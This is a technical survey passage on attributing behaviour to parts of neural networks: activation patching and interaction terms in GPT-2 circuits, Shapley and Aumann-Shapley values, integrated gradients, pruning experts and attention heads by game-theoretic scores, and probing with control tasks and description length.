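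In the greater-than task, a model must continue a sentence like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. The correlation was 0.513 and fell to 0.10 in GPT-2 XL. Vaidvanathan and colleagues attribute the low correlations to larger differences between prompts. But the greater-than prompts differ in only one two-digit number, so the amount of changed text is a poor guide. The formula depends on how far the activations move, and that has to be measured.

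Some benchmarks contain almost no interactions. Researchers often test circuit discovery on transformers built with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into a network's weights, because the correct circuit is then known. INT was zero for every component and input pair in 99 of 129 such networks. Tracr stores each variable in a separate part of the residual stream, so the effects of different components usually just add. A method that does well on these networks may still fail on a trained language model.

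The two rankings miss different parts of the indirect object circuit:

- Ranking by NIE puts too little weight on heads whose work the rest of the model can replace. The four backup heads that behave like name movers fall from ranks 4–12 by PIE to ranks 15–128 by NIE. L9H9 falls from 1st to 12th, and L9H6 from 2nd to 142nd of 144.
- Ranking by PIE misses heads that matter only when others are working. The nine previous token, duplicate token and induction heads are all in the top 26 by NIE, but only L5H5 is in the top 26 by PIE, at 19th.

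The NIE ranking also depends on the baseline. If the corrupted prompt only swaps the names, it still contains a repeated name, and none of the four induction heads ranks in the top 26. One of them, L5H5, ranks second when the corrupted prompt has three unrelated names.

### Ablating several components

Researchers usually score components one at a time and then ablate many of them together. Let Y(R) be the output on the clean prompt when every component in a set R has its corrupted activation. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the damage from ablating a set C is

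$$Y(\varnothing)-Y(C)=\sum_{M\in C}\text{NIE}(M)+\sum_{\substack{T\subseteq C\\|T|\ge 2}}\text{xINT}(T),$$

$$\text{xINT}(T)=-\sum_{R\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|R|}\,Y(R).$$

In an ablation game, the players are model components, a component joins a coalition by being ablated, and the payoff is the resulting damage. A coalition's payoff equals the sum of the dividends of its subsets. The dividend of a single component is its NIE, and the dividend of a larger set is its cross-interaction, xINT.

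Because xINT counts ablated components while INT counts intact ones, the two have opposite signs for a pair. The two-head games show why.

| | OR | AND | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage from ablating A | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Damage from ablating B | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Damage from ablating both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| xINT of the pair | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Dividend when players join by being intact | −1 | 1 | 0 |

More generally, if the components in T are the only players and everything else stays clean, switching between the two ways of counting reverses the sign when T has an even number of components and leaves it unchanged when T has an odd number. xINT also describes how components interact when the rest of the model is intact, whereas a pair's dividend in a game among all 144 heads would describe how the two interact when the other 142 are ablated.

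The NIEs of the 26 circuit heads add up to 5.66, but ablating all 26 together lowers the logit difference by only 4.75, so the cross-interactions among them sum to −0.91. Ablating all 144 heads lowers it by 3.68, which is less than ablating the circuit alone. Ablating all the heads had a smaller effect than ablating the circuit for 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs.

A game with two players, the circuit and the remaining 118 heads, explains this result. Compared with a model that has every head ablated, the circuit alone adds 2.24 to the logit difference, the other heads alone subtract 1.08, and everything together adds 3.68, so the dividend of the pair is 2.52. Without the circuit, the other heads push the model toward the wrong name, so ablating them as well recovers some of the lost logit difference.

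In this game, the Shapley value is about 3.50 for the circuit and 0.18 for the other heads. The 0.18 is the average of the two opposite effects mentioned earlier, +1.44 with the circuit intact and −1.08 without it, so the small value does not mean that the other heads hardly matter.

xINT is negative, as in an AND gate, for all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a previous token, duplicate token or induction head. This fits Wang and colleagues' account, in which the S-inhibition heads use information from the earlier heads. The backup head L10H2 has an xINT of 0.26 with the three name movers together, because ablating them raises its NIE from 0.05 to 0.31.

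However, three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers have an xINT with that group of at most 0.02 in absolute value, so they have about the same effect whether or not the name movers fail. These heads also have a negative INT, which could suggest that they take over when the name movers fail, but INT shows only that a head's effect depends on the rest of the model, not which part it depends on.

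The sign of xINT can also mislead when a head lowers the logit difference, as the negative name movers do. Ablating the S-inhibition head L8H6 halves this effect (L10H7's NIE, for example, changes from −1.25 to −0.62), so the negative name movers depend on the S-inhibition heads. Yet all eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover have a positive xINT, which looks like redundancy.

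Cross-interactions can also correct a description of a circuit. Earlier work on the greater-than task described most of the early MLPs in GPT-2 small as a chain in which each depends on those before it. Ablating the layer 1 MLP lowers the score by 0.374 and ablating the layer 2 MLP lowers it by 0.517, but ablating both lowers it by 1.107. This is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate drops, which means that each MLP partly compensates for the loss of the other.

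### Ten heads in every combination

Aghilar and colleagues tested all 1,024 coalitions of ten heads from the indirect object circuit: three name movers, four S-inhibition heads, one induction head, one duplicate token head and one previous token head. When a head was absent from a coalition, they replaced its output with its average over 30 sentences with no repeated name. They left the other 134 heads of GPT-2 small intact. A coalition's payoff was the average logit difference over 30 prompts. The whole experiment, repeated with five sets of prompts, took about 21 minutes on one CPU.

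They again scored each pair of heads for synergy by its largest positive interaction and for redundancy by its largest negative one, this time over all 256 contexts formed by the other eight heads. They also ran a larger version with 26 heads, 23 of which are in Wang and colleagues' circuit. The table gives averages over the pairs of each type.

| Pairs | Synergy, 10 heads | Redundancy, 10 heads | Synergy, 26 heads | Redundancy, 26 heads |
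|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two name movers | 0.272 | 0.165 | 0.203 | 0.236 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 0.200 | 0.039 | 0.148 | 0.158 |
| Induction and S-inhibition | 0.383 | 0.003 | 0.475 | 0.045 |
| Duplicate token and induction | 0.000 | 0.226 | 0.198 | 0.244 |

The last two rows are consistent with the circuit. Induction heads pass information to the S-inhibition heads, so each type depends on the other. Duplicate token heads and induction heads both supply the position of the repeated name, so either type can partly replace the other.

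The first two rows contradict the paper's summary. According to its caption, redundancy dominates between heads with the same role, and this prediction is described in an appendix as having held. In the ten-head experiment, synergy is larger than redundancy for both roles, and about five times as large for the S-inhibition heads. Redundancy is slightly larger with 26 heads, but there are then about 67 million coalitions, so a search is likely to miss some of the extremes. The evidence doesn't support a general rule that heads with the same role are interchangeable.

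Aghilar and colleagues also report that L10H0, L9H9 and L4H11 are "nearly invisible" to activation patching although they have substantial synergy, but this claim depends on how the paper labels coalitions. Their patching score is the gain from a head when it is the only one of the ten left intact, which is its contribution when it joins first. Mean ablation normally removes one head from the intact model, which measures its contribution when it joins last, and the paper's tables do not list that score. The finding therefore shows that measuring a head's contribution only when it joins first can miss its importance, as in an AND gate, but it does not show that ordinary ablation would miss these heads.

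L9H9's score also depends on what it means for a head to be present. The head contributes −0.05 when it joins first in this game, but its PIE in Vaidvanathan and colleagues' experiment is 2.575. The baselines differ, but the way each method restores the head probably matters more. Denoising pastes in the output that L9H9 produced on the clean prompt, when the S-inhibition heads had already directed its attention to the correct name. When L9H9 joins the ten-head game first, it has to compute its output again while those heads are ablated. Its PIE therefore measures the value of the output it produced with their help, while the −0.05 measures what it can do without them.

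### Patching one site or two

Studies that patch one component at a time cannot generally detect interactions. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, explain this with an upstream component A and a downstream component B. Suppose a single number describes the output of each, with clean values a₀ and b₀, and that B normally computes b = ma + c. Patching A moves the pair along this line, because B responds. Patching B changes b while a stays at a₀. The term

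$$g=(a-a_0)(b-ma-c)$$

is zero in every state that either experiment reaches. Any multiple of g can therefore be added to a hypothesis about how the output depends on a and b without changing its fit to the data. For instance, a cubic polynomial in two variables has ten coefficients, and patching one site at a time can determine only seven independent combinations of them. With five components, it leaves 71.4% of the dimensions undetermined.

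The same gap appears in the game. Running the intact model gives v({A, B}), and patching one component at a time gives v({A}) and v({B}), but the dividend also requires v(∅), the payoff with both components patched.

Trained models do not follow such lines exactly, so Kadu and colleagues measured how visible the term g would be in practice. They examined 185 runs with pairs of attention layers in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. In 171 runs, the mean square of g was more than ten times larger in states reached by patching both layers than in states reached by patching one. In 180 runs, this ratio was higher for g than for at least 95% of randomly chosen terms. These results measure how easily an experiment could detect the interaction, not how strong it is. They planned the analysis after the data had been collected and inspected.

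To measure an actual interaction, they ran all four combinations for S-inhibition heads and name movers in GPT-2 small. If Y(u, w) is the logit difference when A's output is u and B's is w, and 0 stands for the clean output, their transport contrast is

$$T(u,w)=Y(u,w)-Y(u,0)-Y(0,w)+Y(0,0).$$

This is the pair's dividend when all other components respond normally. It is zero if patching the name mover has the same effect whether or not the S-inhibition head has changed.

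The contrast was small. In the median run, its typical size (the root mean square over 256 states) was 2.62% of the name mover's usual effect, although single states could differ more. A replication on 24 new prompts met both size limits that Kadu and colleagues had registered in advance. The comparison with heads outside the circuit was inconclusive because most of their contrasts were too close to the numerical noise.

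This is consistent with the circuit, where S-inhibition heads work by changing what the name movers do, because the experiment fixed the name mover's output at w and the S-inhibition head could not affect it. The contrast measures only how the later layers combine the two outputs, which is almost by addition. If the name mover's output could vary, the interaction would also include the change in that output.

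Running a game in both versions could therefore help show where an interaction arises, which a single set of payoffs doesn't reveal. If the interaction is large when B responds to A and disappears when B's output is fixed, it probably arises on the way from A to B. If it remains, later layers must be combining the two outputs nonlinearly.

### Integrated gradients

The average over orders takes too many runs for a large model, so researchers often use gradients instead. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in 2017, is a gradient method that is itself a game value. To see why, cut every player into a thousand equal pieces and let all the pieces join in random order. When a given piece joins, about the same fraction t of every player is already present. The piece's marginal contribution is its size multiplied by the slope of the payoff at that point. Adding up the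 contributions of player i's pieces gives, as the pieces become smaller,

$$\phi_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x'+t(x-x')\bigr)\,dt,$$

where x is the input and x′ the baseline. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley introduced this value in 1974 for games with a continuum of players. It satisfies efficiency, because the shares add up to f(x) − f(x′).

The Aumann-Shapley value can differ from the ordinary Shapley value because it uses the model's output at intermediate inputs, while the ordinary value uses only inputs in which each player is entirely present or absent. For f = x₁²x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the Shapley values are 1/2 each because the output is 1 if both inputs are present and 0 otherwise. The integrated gradients are ∫₀¹ 2t² dt = 2/3 for x₁ and ∫₀¹ t² dt = 1/3 for x₂. The two methods agree if f is multilinear, meaning linear in each input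 when the others are fixed. The AND gate x₁x₂ and the OR gate x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ are multilinear.

*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to paths through a network. In the paper's small example, the output is d = a + b − ab. The inputs a and b each affect d both directly and through a unit c that multiplies them, and these four paths are the players. The baseline is zero.

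| Path | Removing it from the full model | Adding it first | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a → d | a | a | a |
| b → d | b | b | b |
| a → c → d | −ab | 0 | −ab/2 |
| b → c → d | −ab | 0 | −ab/2 |
| **Sum** | a + b − 2ab | a + b | a + b − ab |

Here, each path's integrated gradient equals its Shapley value, and only these scores add up to the output. Patching paths one at a time counts the product either twice or not at all.

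For inputs of 0 and 1, this network is an OR gate. When both inputs are 1, each has a Shapley value of 1/2, as before. This value is the sum of a direct effect of 1 and an effect of −1/2 through c. A network that computed OR without a multiplying unit would have different paths and could have different path scores, even though its inputs had the same Shapley values. Finer players can therefore bring an attribution closer to the mechanism if the researcher already knows the network's wiring.

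In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, Liu and colleagues patched 100 paths through one neuron in 3,001 contexts each. The integrated gradients stayed close to the patching effects, usually differing from them by much less than the variation between contexts. Liu and colleagues have not tested this on language models.

### Which path the gradients follow

Methods for scoring components and edges in language models also average gradients, but along different paths, and not all of them produce a game value.

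The simplest option is to move one component's activation from its corrupted value to its clean value while everything else stays fixed. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating the slope along this path gives the exact effect of patching that component. This effect is PIE if the rest of the model is in its corrupted state and NIE if the rest is in its clean state. Using more integration steps makes the estimate of that one marginal contribution more accurate, but it doesn't average over contexts.

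Attribution patching estimates a patch's effect from only the slope at the starting point. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) shows that the main error in this estimate is usually ½δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in the component's activation and H contains the second derivatives of the output with respect to that activation. Most of this curvature comes from the later layers. Across three model families, the later layers' curvature was 2 to 66 times the component's own, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Calculating the error term takes one more backward pass, and a five-step version reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1 8B.

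Like INT, this correction uses second derivatives, but it multiplies a component's change by itself, while INT multiplies it by the change in the bypass. Zhang and Wang leave out the products of different components' changes because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of components. Their corrected scores therefore estimate single-component patching better but still omit the interactions.

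A second option is to move all the activations in a layer together. This gives the Aumann-Shapley value of a game among that layer's components, with the earlier part of the stream held fixed. Mueller and colleagues include a method of this kind, EAP-IG-activations, which must repeat the calculation for each layer.

The original EAP-IG, from *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), instead moves the token vectors from one prompt to the other, and the network computes all the later activations from them. If the players were the tokens, integrating along this path would give their Aumann-Shapley values. For an internal component, however, the EAP-IG formula given earlier multiplies the average slope by the total change in activation. This is correct only if, along the path, the slope stays constant or the activation changes at a constant rate.

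A network with one component shows the difference. Suppose the input x rises from 0 to 1, the component computes h = x², and the output is h². The output changes by 1, all of it through h. The slope of the output with respect to h is 2h = 2x², which averages 2/3 over the path. EAP-IG multiplies this average by the total change in h, which is 1, so the component's score is 2/3. Liu and colleagues' method multiplies the slope by the rate of change of h at each point before averaging, which gives ∫2x² · 2x dx = 1.

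EAP-IG scores are therefore not guaranteed to add up to the change in output, even across a whole layer. This may not matter for finding circuits, where only the ranking of the edges counts. On nine of eleven model-task combinations in Mueller and colleagues' comparison, the version that moves the token vectors had a higher CPR than the version that moves activations. However, circuits that outperform the model also get a higher CPR.

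## Shapley values for attention heads, experts and other components

Scoring every head or expert in a large model takes thousands of ablations, so researchers choose a payoff that is quick to compute, such as accuracy on a short test. Some methods avoid ablation by using a payoff such as how often the model uses a component.

### Neurons and heads

*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) scored the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier. Each filter detects one pattern anywhere in an image. The payoff was the classifier's accuracy, and removing a filter meant replacing its output with its average. Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%, while removing 20 random filters had no effect.

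Neuron Shapley removes filters one at a time in random orders. To save computation, it stops each pass once accuracy falls below a threshold and counts the remaining filters' contributions as zero. It also stops sampling filters that are clearly inside or outside the top 100. Each shortcut makes the method roughly ten times faster.

Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, computed Shapley values for the 144 attention heads of XLM-R, a multilingual transformer. They fine-tuned the model on English to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then computed the values separately for 15 languages, with accuracy on 512 examples as the payoff. One head had a positive value for Swahili and a strongly negative value for the other 14 languages. Removing the heads with reliably negative values, between four and nine per language, raised test accuracy in every language, by 0.4 to 3.7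 percentage points.

The gain was larger for Chinese part-of-speech tagging. Removing 18 heads raised accuracy from 50.2% to 62.6%, although removing 18 random heads also raised it, to 55.3%.

Held and Yang ignored coalitions with fewer than half of the heads, because they wanted the scores to describe a mostly intact model. In a game with two heads, this leaves only the effect of removing one head from the full model, which is 0 if either head is enough (OR) and 1 if both are needed (AND). The scores are therefore no longer Shapley values, and they give less credit to heads that can replace each other. *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024) uses the same cutoff to study grammar. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) applies Ghorbani and Zou's sampling to networks that learn tasks one after another.

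### The experts of Mixtral

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, scored the experts of Mixtral-8x7B, a language model with 32 layers of eight experts each. Two experts in each layer process each token. Their method, Multiperturbation Shapley-value Analysis (MSA), is based on lesions, which in neuroscience are damage to part of a brain. They lesioned an expert by leaving its contribution out of the layer's output, and estimated the Shapley values of all 256 experts from 1,000 random orderings. The computation took almost nine days on one GPU.

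MSA can also produce scores with the same shape as a model's output. Because the Shapley value is linear, each number in the output can serve as the payoff of a separate game. Dixit and colleagues did this for a network that generates faces, to find how much each of its 1,987 filters contributed to every pixel of 32 images. The three filters in the last layer produced red, green and blue. Removing a group of filters that contributed to brown hair made the hair blond.

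For Mixtral, the payoffs were scores on nine tasks, so each expert received nine Shapley values. The model had to add, subtract and multiply large numbers, identify five languages, and name capital cities. Experts in the first six layers tended to contribute to all the tasks or to none. In later layers, contributions were similar only for tasks of the same kind. Arithmetic relied heavily on the middle layers, while naming capitals relied on the first and last.

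One expert in the second layer contributed far more than the others. Removing it lowered average accuracy by 16%, from 87.8%, while removing the other seven experts in that layer made little difference.

Dixit and colleagues then used the arithmetic scores to choose which experts to remove before testing the model on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. This was a useful test because the scores came from different problems. The full model solved about 65% of the GSM8K problems. Removing the 70 lowest-scoring experts lowered accuracy by 14%, about as much as removing a single high-scoring expert. Removing the 40 highest-scoring experts lowered accuracy to zero. Removing 40 random experts for comparison would have shown how much of that drop came from choosing the highest-scoring ones.

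These results are good evidence that the scores distinguish experts the model needs from others it can do without. They don't show what the important expert in the second layer computes or which later components use it. If removing an expert garbled all text, performance on arithmetic, languages and capitals would all fall. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that MSA does not explain how a unit works.

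### Attention heads in Llama

Butler and colleagues looked for interactions between attention heads with ProxySPEX, which fits decision trees to the payoffs of random coalitions. They studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers of 32 heads, three layers at a time. The players were the 96 heads in layers 1–3, 14–16 or 30–32, and the payoff was accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history from MMLU. They set the outputs of absent heads to zero and, if k heads remained in a layer, multiplied the layer's combined attention output by 32/k to compensate. Running 5,000 coalitions took about two and a half hours.

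ProxySPEX uses the fitted trees to choose which heads to keep. On the remaining 111 questions, the pruned model was more accurate than models pruned using LASSO, which scores each head separately, or the best of 5,000 random sets of the same size. This shows that accounting for interactions can improve pruning. But each test question is worth 0.9 percentage points, so small differences between methods mean little. The best random set was also chosen for its score on the first 120 questions, which was partly luck.

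Interactions between heads in the same layer mattered more in deeper layers, accounting for 8% of the sum of squared Fourier coefficients in layers 1–3, 23% in layers 14–16 and 39% in layers 30–32. The share from single heads fell from 80% to 51%, while the share from interactions across layers stayed between 10% and 12%.

These percentages are not shares of the dividends. In the AND game, for example, single heads account for two thirds of the sum even though their dividends are zero.

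The rescaling can also create interactions within a layer. Suppose a layer has two heads that add a and b to the payoff. Together they give a + b, but when only one is present, the rescaling doubles its output to give 2a or 2b. The pair's dividend is then (a + b) − 2a − 2b = −(a + b), although the heads' contributions are additive. The effect is smaller with 32 heads, and the rescaling was the same at every depth, so it may not explain the growth. Repeating the experiment with average outputs instead of zeros would help settle this.

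### Layers and single weights

Some pruning methods remove individual weights instead of whole components, which requires choosing how many to remove from each layer. *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) treats the layers as players and removes fewer weights from layers with higher Shapley values. The payoff is 1 divided by the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text.

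With the reciprocal of perplexity as the payoff, even independent improvements interact. For example, if two layers each halve the perplexity, it might be 40 with neither layer, 20 with either one and 10 with both. The pair's dividend is then 1/10 − 1/20 − 1/20 + 1/40 = 1/40. The dividend would be zero if the payoff were the negative logarithm of the perplexity.

Most coalitions of layers hardly work as models. With only the first and last layers left, for example, the last one receives input that it never received in training. Sun, Yu and colleagues therefore score each layer using only coalitions in which that layer and its nearest neighbours may be absent and all others stay in place. With a window of five layers, the 32-layer LLaMA-7B needs 512 coalitions instead of 4.3 billion.

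Removing 70% of LLaMA-7B's weights with SparseGPT, an existing pruning method, raised perplexity from 5.68 to 18.42 when every layer lost the same share, and to 15.10 when the shares were based on Shapley values. With Wanda, another pruning method, perplexity after pruning was 70.84 with equal shares and 34.95 with Shapley-based shares. Pruning some layers more than others clearly helps, but a comparison with equal shares doesn't show that Shapley values are the best way to set the shares.

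The window avoids evaluating broken models but misses some redundancy. If layers 5 and 20 do the same job, each is always present when the other is scored, so both appear unimportant. MSA can detect this kind of redundancy because it includes coalitions of every size. But in a random order, an expert joins when, on average, about half of the others are missing. Removing 40 well-chosen experts reduced Mixtral's GSM8K accuracy to zero, so many of these coalitions may barely work, and their payoffs may have little to do with how the intact model operates.

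*Model Shapley* (2025) treats every individual weight as a player. With billions of weights, running the model on coalitions of them is infeasible, so the paper estimates the Shapley values from a second-order approximation that needs only one backward pass. This approximation includes interactions between pairs of weights but leaves out those among three or more.

### A game about attention patterns

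Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, uses a different kind of game, in which the payoff is how varied the heads' attention patterns are. He derives the game from the free energy principle, a theory of the brain, by treating heads as agents. He ran models on 500 maths problems from GSM8K and recorded where each head attended most. A coalition's payoff is the joint entropy of its heads' records, which is higher when their combined pattern varies more between problems. This payoff requires no ablation and doesn't depend on whether the model answers correctly.

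For a pair of heads, Bouchaffra defines the dividend as

$$I(i;j)=H_i+H_j-H_{ij},$$

where H is entropy. This is the mutual information, which measures how much one head's record reveals about the other's. It has the opposite sign to the usual dividend of the entropy game, H_ij − H_i − H_j. In the models he tested, GPT-2, BERT and TinyLlama, the pair dividends were positive and all the triple dividends he computed were negative, which he interprets as redundancy among heads.

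The sample is too small to support this interpretation. With 500 examples, the largest possible entropy is ln 500, or about 6.215, which a head reaches if its record differs for every example. Two such heads also have a joint entropy of 6.215, so their estimated mutual information is 6.215 even if they are unrelated. Bouchaffra reports this value for nearly every pair of heads in BERT's first layer.

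The limit can also explain why some triples have negative dividends. If heads 0 and 2 of GPT-2's first layer are at the maximum and head 1 has an entropy of 5.403, the triple's dividend is −5.403 under his sign convention, which is about the value he reports.

Bouchaffra's importance score for a head adds its entropy to half of its mutual information with each other head in the layer. In the entropy game, where a set of heads is worth its joint entropy, the Shapley value instead subtracts part of the shared information. For example, two heads with identical records and an entropy of 1 have a joint entropy of 1, so their Shapley values are 1/2 each. Bouchaffra's formula gives each 3/2, so duplication raises a head's score.

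The score still has some practical use. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% of GPT-2's heads raised perplexity on GSM8K from 28.4 to 33.4. Removing random heads instead raised it to about 38.0, although random pruning sometimes did better when it removed less than about 12% of heads. If most heads are at the maximum entropy, the score mainly ranks heads by their own entropy. In that case, the result suggests that heads with less varied attention are somewhat safer to remove, but not that the dividends identify redundancy.

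### A game on the network's graph

*Playing the Network Backward* (Zimmermann, Berend et al., 2026) uses a non-cooperative game to describe methods that pass a model's output back through the network, such as gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation. Two opponents play on the network's graph, starting at the output. The neurons are positions in the game, not players, and there are no coalitions or baselines.

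Suppose the output is max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) and both inputs are 1. The first player can stop for a payoff of zero or continue, and continues because 2 − 1 is positive. The game then moves to a random input, chosen in proportion to the size of its weight, so x₁ has probability 2/3 and x₂ has 1/3. All later payoffs are multiplied by 3, the sum of the weights' sizes. A negative weight passes the turn to the opponent, so visits to x₂ count against the first player. The expected number of visits, weighted by this multiplier and sign, is 3 × 2/3 = 2 for x₁ and −3 × 1/3 = −1 for x₂. These are the gradients of the output. If 2x₁ − x₂ were negative, the first player would stop and both gradients would be zero.

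In a second version, the players choose the next neuron themselves and receive a bonus for spreading their choices over several neurons. With a bonus of a particular size, the visits reproduce a common family of relevance propagation rules.

These games describe routes through the network, which Shapley values do not. But the routes depend on the rules of the game as well as the network, and Zimmermann and colleagues call their results "representation theorems, not mechanistic inevitabilities". The exact results for transformers hold the attention weights fixed, as attribution graphs do, so they do not explain why a head attends where it does.

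The experiments used image classifiers. On ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, the best new rule placed 71% of its positive attribution on the labelled object, compared with 64% for the best existing method. Existing relevance propagation rules were better at identifying pixels whose removal changes the output. Zimmermann and colleagues also replaced layers of trained networks with random weights and compared the routes and heat maps before and after. How similar an image's routes stayed was almost unrelated to how similar its heat maps stayed (rank correlations were at most 0.19 in absolute value), so similar attributions can come from different routes.

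### Active or needed

Models with experts record which ones they use for every token, so this information is available without extra computation. *SHAPE* (Zhang, 2026) uses it to define a game without running the model separately for each combination of experts. A combination's payoff is the number of times the router, the part of a layer that assigns tokens to experts, chooses it on 25 examples of a task. If a model always uses eight experts, it never uses only seven, so *SHAPE* estimates the payoff of a combination of seven from how many of the observed combinations include it.

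After SHAPE removed 40% of its experts, Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged 81.3% on seven benchmarks, compared with 82.9% for the full model. Removing the experts that the router chose least often gave 57.3%, and EASY-EP, an earlier method, gave 79.1%. Almost all of SHAPE's lead over EASY-EP came from one set of science questions, on which the model pruned with SHAPE scored nine points higher than the full model. On the other six benchmarks, SHAPE averaged 83.6% and EASY-EP averaged 83.4%.

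SHAPE's scores are useful for pruning, but they measure how the router behaves rather than what the experts contribute. An expert whose output was always zero would get the same score as a useful one if the router chose it in the same combinations.

Lesions measure contributions more directly, though the result depends on what happens to the tokens that would have gone to the missing expert. *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning* separates the two effects for a layer whose output is the sum of expert outputs f, each multiplied by a weight g. *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning* (2026) considers a router that replaces the missing expert j with expert r and adjusts the other weights to g′. The output then changes by

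$$y-y'=g_jf_j-\Bigl[\sum_i(g'_i-g_i)f_i+g'_rf_r\Bigr],$$

where i runs over the experts that remain in use. The first term is the lost contribution and the bracket is the effect of rerouting. If two experts and their possible replacement all output 2 and the weights are always 1/2, removing one expert without a replacement halves the layer's output from 2 to 1. Rerouting leaves it at 2.

Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lit Up but Not Needed*, compared the router's choices with the effects of removing experts in three vision-language models. They looked for experts that image tokens use more than ten times as often as text tokens do, and more often than they would under uniform routing. Qwen3-VL has 727 such experts out of 6,144, and they receive a quarter of the router's choices for image tokens. The table shows how removing experts changed average accuracy on five tests with images, in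 percentage points.

| Experts removed | Qwen3-VL | Kimi-VL | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts used almost only by image tokens | −0.8 | +1.8 | −1.0 |
| Random experts, same number | −2.4 | +0.2 | −1.0 |
| Every expert, at image positions only | −3.0 | −2.0 | −25.5 |
| Every expert, at text positions only | −45 | −37.2 | −37.0 |

The experts that specialize in images are therefore active but not needed. They receive the more detailed parts of an image, and their outputs are of ordinary size. In Qwen3-VL, rerouting their tokens and dropping their outputs both led to the same conclusion.

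This kind of lesion measures what a group of experts contributes when it joins last, so it can't distinguish a group with no effect from one that other experts can replace. The third row helps separate these cases. Gemma-4 needs some experts at image positions but not the specialized ones, so others can apparently replace them, as in an OR gate. Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL lose little even without any experts at those positions, so there is much less to replace. The exception is reading text in images, which depends on experts at image positions in all three models.

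Removing an expert only at image positions or only at text positions amounts to splitting it into two players, one for image tokens and one for text tokens. Ge and colleagues used this to study the 16 experts in each layer of Qwen3-VL that receive the most image tokens. Of these, 344 process almost only image tokens and 424 also process text, and the two groups receive similar shares of the image tokens. Removing the 344 lowered average accuracy on eight tests by 0.7 points, while removing the 424 lowered it by 31.5. Removing the 424 only at image positions lowered it by 1.0 point, and removing them only at text positions lowered it by 30.0. The 424 therefore matter for answering questions about images mainly because of how they process the text, which a single Shapley value for each expert would not show.

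The specialized experts seem to result largely from load balancing, which encourages the router to spread tokens across all experts. Kimi-VL balances the load with a learned adjustment to each expert's routing score. When Ge and colleagues switched the adjustment off, the number of specialized experts fell from 144 to 53, and accuracy on each test changed by at most five points, which is within the noise.

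## What probing shows

A Shapley value may show that a model depends on a certain head or expert, but not what information that component carries. Researchers look for that information by keeping the model's weights fixed and training a probe on the activations that labelled text produces at one layer.

Most probes are linear. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, use the standard form

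$$p(y\mid h)=\mathrm{softmax}(Wh+b).$$

Here h is the activation vector for a word and y is a label, such as "noun". Each row of W gives one label's score as a weighted sum of the numbers in h, b adjusts the scores, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. Training chooses W and b to minimize the cross-entropy,

$$-\sum_i \log p(y_i\mid h_i),$$

which is small when the probe gives the correct labels high probabilities.

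If the probe is accurate on new text, the activations contain the property in a form that a weighted sum can extract. The accuracy doesn't show that any later layer extracts it. Part of speech, the standard example, is among the easiest properties to decode, according to *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of 147 probing studies.

### Control tasks and description length

A flexible probe can learn a property from its own training data instead of finding it in the activations. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks, which give each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same in every sentence. A probe can predict these tags only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random tags.

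On ELMo, an earlier language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points, so it could have done much of the real task by memorization. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

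Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that control tasks rely on the assumption that the activations can't contain the random labels. But a control label depends only on the word, so activations that identify the word clearly make the control task easier for any probe. Low selectivity can therefore come from the activations as well as from the probe.

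*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. A label takes one bit if the probe gives it probability 1/2, and two bits if the probability is 1/4. The sender must also convey the probe. One way to do this is to send the labels in blocks. The sender encodes the first 0.1% with a code that treats all labels as equally likely. Sender and receiver then train identical probes on those labels, use them to encode and decode the next block, and retrain on everything sent so far. The message is long if the probe needs many examples before it predicts well.

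For ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers scored 97.5% on parts of speech and 91.9% on control tags. The messages encoding the tags took 96 kilobits for parts of speech and 515 kilobits for control tags. The accuracies differ much less because accuracy doesn't measure how much the probe had to learn.

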